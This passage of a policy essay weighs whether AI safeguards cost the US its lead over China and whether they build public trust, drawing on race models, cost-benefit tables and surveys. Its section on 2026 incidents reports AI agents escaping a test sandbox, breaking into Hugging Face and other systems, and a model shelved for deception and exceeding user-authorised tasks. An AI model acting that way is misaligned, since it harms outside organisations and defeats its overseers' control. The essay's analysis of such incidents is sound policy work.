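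Still, Abiri is right that speed alone does not protect a lead. Researchers change jobs, companies publish their methods, and rivals steal or distil each other's models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese developers, who would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight. Even a government that cared only about winning should therefore keep the safeguards that protect model weights.

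Abiri's answer is weakest on the possibility that a lead keeps growing. If AI does more and more AI research, a developer three months ahead could use its better model to widen the gap. Abiri replies that early rules on chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them, but neither technology could improve itself.

Parrack argues, more convincingly, that compounding favours whoever has the most computing power. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American developer could then spend some of its computing power on safety and still keep pace. This works only if export controls hold, and it could fail if China pooled its computing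 power while American companies kept theirs separate.

### How much do safeguards slow a developer?

Abiri argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation, but most of his evidence comes from other industries. British financial start-ups that tested products under a regulator's supervision got authorisation 40 percent faster than usual. But the regulator chose which firms took part, so those firms may have been stronger to begin with. He also presents a survey of institutional investors as early evidence from AI regulation, but the investors were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

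Drug approval is a more useful comparison. The typical American review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. A review of AI models could likewise be quick if the government hired enough reviewers.

Some AI delays are now on record:

| Cause | Length | What had to wait |
|---|---|---|
| China's security assessment of Baidu's ERNIE Bot, 2023 | About six months | The public launch |
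| The US government's request over GPT-5.6, 2026 | 12 days | The broad launch |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | Release to trusted partners |
| Failed training runs, pauses and a cancelled release at OpenAI, 2026 | "Weeks to months", according to Parrack | Training and a launch |

Abiri's own example of Baidu weakens his argument here. China delayed the company's model for six months to check it, which is twice the shortest recent estimate of the American lead. But the delay also weakens the claim that a rival will not wait, since China held back one of its own leading companies. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the government had standardised the paperwork.

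The first three delays held up a release rather than research. A developer can train its next model while officials examine the last one, so a 30-day review does not put it 30 days behind. The developer does lose revenue and user feedback, and a government that wants the model for defence has to wait.

OpenAI's delays came largely from things going wrong. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace could avoid such setbacks and be at least as fast overall as rushing. That is plausible, but nobody can observe how fast a more cautious OpenAI would have moved. Its precautions might have delayed it more than the setbacks did.

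The clearest case of a safeguard delaying a product is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026). The delay left OpenAI without a new flagship model for a few weeks, but it avoided selling customers an agent that might exceed its instructions.

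OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The financial cost is harder to establish. Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking reform after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. Frontier developers have not published comparable figures for safety work. If AI rules also impose large fixed costs, those costs will burden start-ups far more than OpenAI.

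### Does arriving first add security?

Abiri worries about disinformation in the near term, biological weapons in the next few years, and AI that people cannot control after that. He argues that in each period deregulation removes the tools that would limit the harm, such as labels on synthetic video, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and tests before deployment.

That argument is good but limited, because American labelling rules do not bind a foreign intelligence service that runs an open-weight model. Abiri also overstates how quickly developers lose control of their models. He says that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but Meta released those weights deliberately, and the article he cites, from March 2023, concerns an earlier model.

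The events of 2026 support his argument better than his own examples do. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July was running OpenAI's models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test them in an environment it believed was isolated, and they got out of it. Parrack lists other cases from that summer in which OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

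Other developers have reported similar incidents. Meta disclosed in August that its AI had hacked another company. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

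Woodward and Rogoyski object to reports that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". They argue that the models pursued the goal their operators had set, and that the operators had not enforced any limits on how to reach it. This view places responsibility on the operators, whom a regulator can hold to account. The case also shows a gap in current policy, because a review before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it.

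These incidents harmed outsiders, including the government of a close American ally, though none was a catastrophe. They happened at companies with some of the best safety teams in the industry, so a country that told its developers to move faster and check less should expect more such incidents.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of why competitors cut safety even when they all fear a disaster. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds powerful AI first. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

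A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.6 and the follower 0.4, both know this, and enmity is total. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, it scores 0.3. The follower can beat that by choosing a safety level just under 0.1. That level gives it almost a 10 percent chance of success, which it prefers to letting the leader win.

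The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.2, which raises its score to 0.4. The follower could match that score only by abandoning safety altogether, which would make disaster certain and gain it nothing. So the leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

The same reasoning works for any lead. If the leader's safety level is s and its lead is Δ, the follower can draw level by choosing s − Δ, which is also its chance of success if it wins. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e) to the follower. The two are equal when:

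s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

| Lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster, total enmity (e = 1) | Chance of disaster, half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the risk from 80 to 60 percent, and halving the enmity has the same effect. More competitors usually raise the risk, and so does more information, because teams that know they are closely matched cut safety further. When enmity is total and capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, two teams face a 50 percent risk if they know nothing about anyone's capability, and an average risk of 67 percent if they know both capabilities. For five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 percent.

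The percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues had in mind a disaster that destroys everything of value, though *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on their model, notes that the model can also represent lesser disasters. The lesson for policy is that a lead gives a developer room to be careful.

Chip controls widen the American lead by reducing China's capability. On this model, a government that restricts exports to stay ahead and then drops safeguards to get further ahead wastes much of what the restrictions achieved.

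But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to improve safety. In the model, the leader always does this, because winning by a wider margin brings no extra benefit. A real developer can earn more money from a wider margin, and a government may want one for its armed forces.

The leading American developers are also racing one another. Chip controls on China don't widen the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, which can buy the same chips. If each fears the other more than any Chinese company, the American lead over China gives neither much room to slow down. A safety rule that bound every American developer would help, because none could gain on the others by ignoring it.

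### What changes in later models?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and a disaster harms everyone. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which a developer that cuts corners risks losing its own gains. A developer that follows safety procedures half the time runs half the risk of one that never does. The events of 2026 partly fit both models, since OpenAI lost weeks of work and outsiders suffered the break-ins.

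In standard investment theory, waiting is worthwhile when a costly, irreversible decision might go badly wrong. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a winner-takes-all prize reduces the value of waiting, even when a disaster would ruin everyone.

Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading company's capability gets ahead of safety, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Both companies race if that risk is low, but if it is high, the leader pauses to let safety catch up, without any government telling it to. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible, and each company may race only because it expects the other to.

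When the risk is the same at any distance beyond the safety threshold, two evenly matched companies at that threshold do better by pacing together than by racing together if:

yearly risk of disaster > (1 − g) × growth in profits when both race

If safety research advances at half of full racing speed and racing raises both companies' profits by 20 percent a year, pacing is better for both once the risk exceeds 10 percent a year. Faster safety research lowers that threshold, so spending on safety can make pacing easier to sustain.

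Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when a company can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that knowledge of capabilities raises the risk, but the teams in their analysis cannot watch each other and adjust. American and Chinese developers can, so Fudenberg and Koh's later result is probably the better guide. It supports disclosing the capabilities of models still in the laboratory as well as those already released.

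*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers in the period between AI that automates programming and AI that outperforms the best human scientists. Gan assumes that if they race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. He estimates that a rule setting the same research pace for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 percent. The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison matters more than the percentages.

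In Gan's model, making every developer spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, would lower the risk only to 53.6 percent if they kept racing. A developer that holds back alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals only partly slow down. The White House accord of September 2026 binds six companies to safety audits but does not limit their speed, so in Gan's model it would not slow the race.

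If developers halved the share of computing power they spend on capability research, the period would last only 22.1 months instead of 18, because their total computing power keeps growing. But even a four-month delay would exceed the shortest estimates of the American lead if China didn't slow down as well.

Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Chip controls are one possible form of throttling, and if the United States had already sold China the best chips, it would have less to threaten China with or offer in a deal.

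### When does dropping a safeguard pay?

Dropping a particular safeguard makes a country more secure only if:

added chance of leading × value of leading > added chance of a severe incident × cost of the incident

The numbers below are purely illustrative, and value and cost are in the same arbitrary units.

| Type of model | Added chance of leading | Value of leading | Expected gain | Added chance of incident | Cost of incident | Expected loss |
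|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 |
| Skilled hacker | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 3% | 1,000 | 30 |
| AI researcher | 5% | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 20,000 | 1,000 |

In this example, dropping the safeguard is worthwhile for the chatbot but not for the other two. As models become more capable, the benefit of leading and the harm from accidents both grow, so rising stakes alone don't settle the argument. It depends on which grows faster. The US government seems to have revised its estimate of this balance in 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the government's turn towards oversight to models that could find security flaws with extraordinary speed.

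The answer also depends heavily on how bad it would be to lose. If officials valued leading at 20,000 in the last row, the gain would equal the loss, and they would accept an extra percentage point of risk for every percentage point added to their chance of leading. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

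A rival's response can change the result too. If China answered by dropping the same safeguard, the added chance of leading, shown in the last row, might fall from 5 percent to 1 percent. The expected gain would drop to 100, while the expected loss would be at least 1,000 because China's developers would also have more accidents. The title of Abiri's paper refers to this risk, which is smaller if China would have dropped the safeguard anyway or never had it.

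The expected loss depends on what the safeguard achieves. A delay before public release, for example, helps only if defenders use the time. Commey counts early access for selected defenders as a success if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the delay lasts τ years, his assumptions give:

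chance of success = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With Commey's baseline of 0.95 for λ, a 30-day delay has a 61 percent chance of success if defenders need a month on average, but only a 27 percent chance if they need three. A government that cannot get hospitals and power companies to patch their systems quickly will gain much less from delaying a model, though the delay costs the developer just as much.

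Whether dropping a safeguard helps can therefore depend on the safeguard, even for the same model. Protecting the weights from theft is usually easy to justify, because it reduces the risk of misuse and helps to preserve the lead. So is containing agents during tests, since an escape can set a developer back by weeks. A filter that blocks ordinary debugging is harder to justify if attackers can get the same help from an open-weight model. Loosening it would add little risk and make the product more useful to the people who have to fix software flaws.

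## Do safeguards sustain public trust, and does trust lead people to use AI?

A safeguard that slows a developer down could still help its country if it made people trust AI more. On this argument, people who trust AI use it more and accept the policies and data centres it needs, which brings the country revenue and computing power. An opinion column in The Manila Times (2026) applies this to OpenAI and Anthropic, which still spend more cash than they take in. To justify their valuations, they need more users, government contracts and building permits, and a distrustful public makes all of these harder to get.

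### What people say they want

Most Americans say they would accept slower AI development in return for safety rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey, reported by Vigers and Lall in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Support for the rules was high among both Democrats (88 percent) and Republicans (79 percent).

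Seventy-nine percent of the respondents also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was ahead in AI, while 12 percent thought the United States was.

Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, and few people would object to "safety" in general. But polls that present the case for speed more directly get similar answers. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, described in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority chose stricter regulation even when warned that America might lose its lead to China. *The AI Safety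 Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found in June 2026 that 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 percent to 21.

Americans have much less confidence in the people who would write the rules. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) summarises Pew surveys in which 67 percent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 percent distrusted companies to manage it. This may be why 72 percent of Gallup's respondents wanted independent experts to test AI systems, compared with 48 percent for the government and 37 percent for the companies.

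Two large international surveys show how much opinion varies between countries. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked 48,340 people in 47 countries whether current laws and safeguards were enough to make AI safe. They ran the survey between November 2024 and January 2025 for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary regulations in December 2025. Each regulation aimed at either safety or innovation, and respondents chose the safety versions 12 percentage points more often.

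| Country | Consider current safeguards adequate | Preference for safety over innovation |
|---|---|---|
| India | 73% | Modest |
| China | 69% | Not statistically significant |
| Brazil | 54% | Medium |
| South Africa | 52% | Medium |
| Germany | 33% | Strong |
| Britain | 33% | Strong |
| United States | 29% | Strong |

People's views of their safeguards seem to depend little on what the law requires. Germans were hardly more satisfied than Americans, although the EU had passed its AI Act and the United States had no comparable law. On questions that Gillespie and colleagues asked in both 2022 and 2024, the share of Germans who considered the rules adequate fell from 41 to 31 percent, though the EU completed the Act in between. Most of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect, but few people follow AI law closely. Across the 47 countries, 83 percent knew of no law or policy on AI where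 they lived.

The American trend is also hard to attribute to safeguards. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose to 31 percent in 2025, the year President Trump revoked the federal reporting duties, and slipped to 27 percent in 2026. It fell most among adults under 30, from 30 to 20 percent. Over the same year, the share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent, which may explain their loss of trust better than any change in safety rules.

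### Do safeguards raise trust?

People say that safeguards make them more willing to trust AI. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 83 percent said they would be more willing to trust an AI system that had assurances such as monitoring, human oversight or outside checks. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* found that 72 percent of people in Britain would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62 percent two years earlier.

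Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model of trust in AI. The strongest predictor was a combination of two beliefs: that current safeguards are adequate, and that companies, governments and other institutions will use AI in the public interest. The second belief is already a form of trust, so we should expect it to predict trust in AI. Optimistic people may also give positive answers to every question. Experiments avoid these problems by randomly assigning people different descriptions of AI systems.

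In two recent experiments, people chose between pairs of imaginary AI systems. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,000 American adults, who imagined that AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) studied 1,919 American job seekers, who chose which system should judge their applications.

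| Setting | Change to the AI system | Rise in how often people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 11.1 points |
| Diagnosis | Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous hospital group | 11.1 points |
| Diagnosis | Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 points |
| Diagnosis | A clinician is present | 18.4 points |
| Diagnosis | The AI beats a specialist, instead of doing worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points |
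| Hiring | Independent audit for bias | 6.8 points |
| Hiring | A human reviews rejections | 15.6 points |
| Hiring | The AI only makes suggestions and a human decides | 28.7 points |
| Hiring | Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 percent | 28.5 points |

An 11-point rise means that people chose about 56 percent of the visits with FDA approval and 44 percent of those without it. The effect is real, but much smaller than that of good performance or a human decision-maker. The experiment may understate the value of approval, because participants were told how well the AI performed. Real patients cannot measure that, and may believe a company's claims only because a regulator has checked them. The experiment may also overstate the value of approval, because a side-by-side comparison draws attention to details that a busy patient would overlook.

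In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) partly addressed that second problem by also showing 340 American patients one label at a time for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Information about regulatory approval, a doctor's oversight, performance and the benefit over ordinary care raised the odds of a higher rating for trust or intended use by 47 to 73 percent. Details of how the maker would manage safety problems mattered less.

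Other experiments have found almost no effect on trust. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), 520 people imagined letting an adviser invest an inheritance for them. Some read that a reliable agency had certified their automated adviser, others read that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would respect their preferences, and others got no assurance. The assurances barely changed people's trust or the sum they handed over. Their trust changed substantially when they learned that an investment had succeeded or failed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI also had little effect on citizens' trust in government systems. Their existing views on privacy and government predicted their answers better.

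The difference may come from how familiar people are with a safeguard. Most Americans have heard of the FDA, but few investors know what a mathematical proof about software guarantees. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) discusses another explanation, which is that labels help most when people consider a system moderately trustworthy and do little when they consider it very trustworthy or very untrustworthy.

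These results apply only loosely to frontier models. FDA approval and a right of appeal protect the person who uses the system. A filter that stops someone else from writing malware protects strangers, and an ordinary customer may notice it only when it blocks a harmless request. Securing a model's weights against theft is even less visible. Such safeguards may be worth having, but the experiments give little reason to expect them to attract customers.

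### When does trust reward safe developers?

A weak safeguard can earn undeserved trust if people reward the appearance of safety. Wang and colleagues found that job seekers valued an audit about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10 percent of qualified applicants as when it rejected 30 percent. They were told only that an audit was available, not whether it was any good. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for AI in cars that used either "trustworthy" or "reliable". Those who read "trustworthy" credited the AI with more goodwill, but the word did not change their judgements of particular driving scenarios. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that even an honest notice that a chatbot is AI can increase a user's trust without good reason.

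Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, use game theory to work out when trust encourages safe development. They define trust as checking less often. A developer and a user interact over r rounds. The developer earns b in each round that the user adopts its product, and spends c on making the product safe. If it sells an unsafe product, it pays a penalty v, which represents regulation. The table shows the developer's average earnings per round.

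| User's behaviour | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses the product and never checks | b − c | b − v |
| Checks, and leaves if the product is unsafe | b − c | (b − v) ÷ r |
| Never uses the product | −c | 0 |

Users who never check reward safety only if the penalty exceeds the cost of being safe, or v > c. Users who check and leave reward it if:

b − c > (b − v) ÷ r

Suppose b is 10, c is 3, v is 1 and there are ten rounds. If users never check, a safe developer earns 7 a round and an unsafe one earns 9. If users check, the unsafe developer sells its product only once and averages 0.9 a round. When some users check and the rest never do, safety is more profitable as long as at least a quarter of them check, so the users who check also protect those who don't.

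Checking takes effort, so once most developers are safe, a user who never checks gets the same benefit for less trouble. Fewer people then check, and unsafe products become profitable again. Bashir and colleagues find that safe, widely used AI lasts only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and occasional checks remain easy enough for users to keep making. For example, a user might check the first three of ten rounds and then each later round with a 10 percent chance, which averages 3.7 checks instead of ten. Their model can also settle into a state in which nearly everyone uses unsafe AI, so high adoption does not prove that a product is safe.

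The penalty in this model is fixed, but real regulators can neglect their work. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) therefore includes regulators as players who choose whether to enforce the rules. If enforcement is not too expensive, users can push regulators to enforce the rules by trusting AI only where the regulator has a good record. The public must be able to see what the regulator does for this to work, but the American framework for reviewing frontier models is unpublished. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 percent of US adults supported making AI companies publish their safety-test results.

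Ordinary users cannot do much of this checking themselves. Two in three employees in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues said they relied on AI output without evaluating it. Even someone who checks every answer would not learn whether the model's weights are secure or whether the model would help a criminal. Independent testers, journalists and large customers have to check these things for them.

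### Does trust lead people to use AI?

More than a billion people use AI, including many who say they distrust it. Pew found that 49 percent of American adults use chatbots, although 40 percent expect AI to make society worse. Gillespie and colleagues found that the share of employees using AI at work across 17 countries rose from 54 percent in 2022 to 67 percent in 2024, while people's willingness to rely on AI fell in most of those countries. This suggests that distrust is not the main thing holding people back.

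People who use AI trust it more. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 46 percent of users had at least some trust in AI to make fair decisions, compared with 31 percent of all adults. But people may come to trust AI because they find it useful, rather than start using it because they trust it. About half of employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they would be left behind if they did not use AI, so some may feel they have little choice. People also trust AI's technical ability more than its safety or its effect on society, which would explain why someone might use a chatbot every day and still want stricter laws.

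Trust probably affects what people use AI for more than whether they use it at all. The Next Web reports that only 13 percent of Americans used chatbots for news and 10 percent for emotional support. People who let a chatbot rewrite an email may not let it manage their savings or diagnose an illness, though the medical experiments suggest that good oversight could persuade some of them. A country could therefore have many AI users and still be slow to adopt AI in hospitals, banks and public services, where much of the economic benefit may lie.

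### Political support and data centres

Low trust can also lead voters to demand restrictions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that Americans who trusted AI and AI companies less were more likely to support slowing development or banning some advanced systems. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulation in general. The results are compatible, because people who trust the companies may still want ordinary rules while rejecting a ban.

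Public hostility could limit a country's AI capacity most clearly through opposition to data centres, which need land, electricity and permission from local officials who answer to voters. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026, found that 49 percent opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent supported them. Strong opponents alone made up 31 percent of respondents.

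Strong opponents alone, at 31 percent of everyone surveyed, outnumbered supporters.

Model safeguards would not remove much of this opposition, because local disputes over data centres tend to concern energy costs and the effect on the neighbourhood. Only 14 percent of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's respondents expected AI to have a good effect on household utility bills. Protecting residents from higher bills would address that complaint more directly than model testing would. Distrust of AI may still make people less willing to put up with these problems, since 65 percent of the same respondents said the government had done too little to regulate it.

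### Why is trust high in China?

China requires companies to assess and register public AI services, and 69 percent of Chinese respondents considered their country's safeguards adequate. They were also unusually aware of the rules. In China, 49 percent knew of a law or policy on AI, compared with 17 percent across all 47 countries. These figures are consistent with the idea that strict rules produce trust, but they may not prove it.

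But people in less democratic countries generally report more favourable views of AI. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared the same 47 countries on a 0-to-10 democracy index. After adjustment for income, education, knowledge of AI and other differences, a country five points higher on the index scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on seven-point scales of attitudes to AI. The link remained statistically significant for acceptance of AI and for how trustworthy people considered it, but not for trust itself. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to unexplained official decisions may accept unexplained decisions from machines more easily. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise government policy in a survey.

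Political systems cannot be the whole explanation, because India holds competitive elections and its people are even more satisfied with their country's safeguards than people in China are. People in both countries report high use of AI and many benefits from it. The data cover only 47 countries, which differ in many ways, so they cannot show how much of the public trust in China comes from its rules.

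### Do foreign buyers treat safeguards as a selling point?

A reputation for good regulation may help a country's exporters. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, where a median of 53 percent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China. According to The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation*, majorities in India, Israel, Kenya and Nigeria trusted the United States. People's general opinion of each country or bloc strongly influenced their answers, so the figures don't only measure trust in its AI rules.

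This kind of trust has not determined which AI models succeed. The EU leads on trust but has few of the top models, while Chinese models have spread widely because they are cheap and open. Some safeguards have put customers off, such as Anthropic's storage of Fable users' data.

Foreign customers seem to care more about control of their data than about model safeguards. The Next Web reports an international poll by the research company Public First in which more than three-quarters of respondents said it was important to keep their data in their own country. Many admired Chinese AI without trusting it. American suppliers have also had a trust problem since the shutdown of June 2026. Better model safeguards would not reassure a customer whose main fear is that the US government will cut off the service.

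Governments can require safeguards whether or not customers ask for them. From December 2027, an American company will have to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to sell applicant-screening software in the EU. If it has dropped the necessary safeguards at home, it will have to rebuild them. The American AI Exports Program, which requires no model safeguards, does little to prepare such a company.
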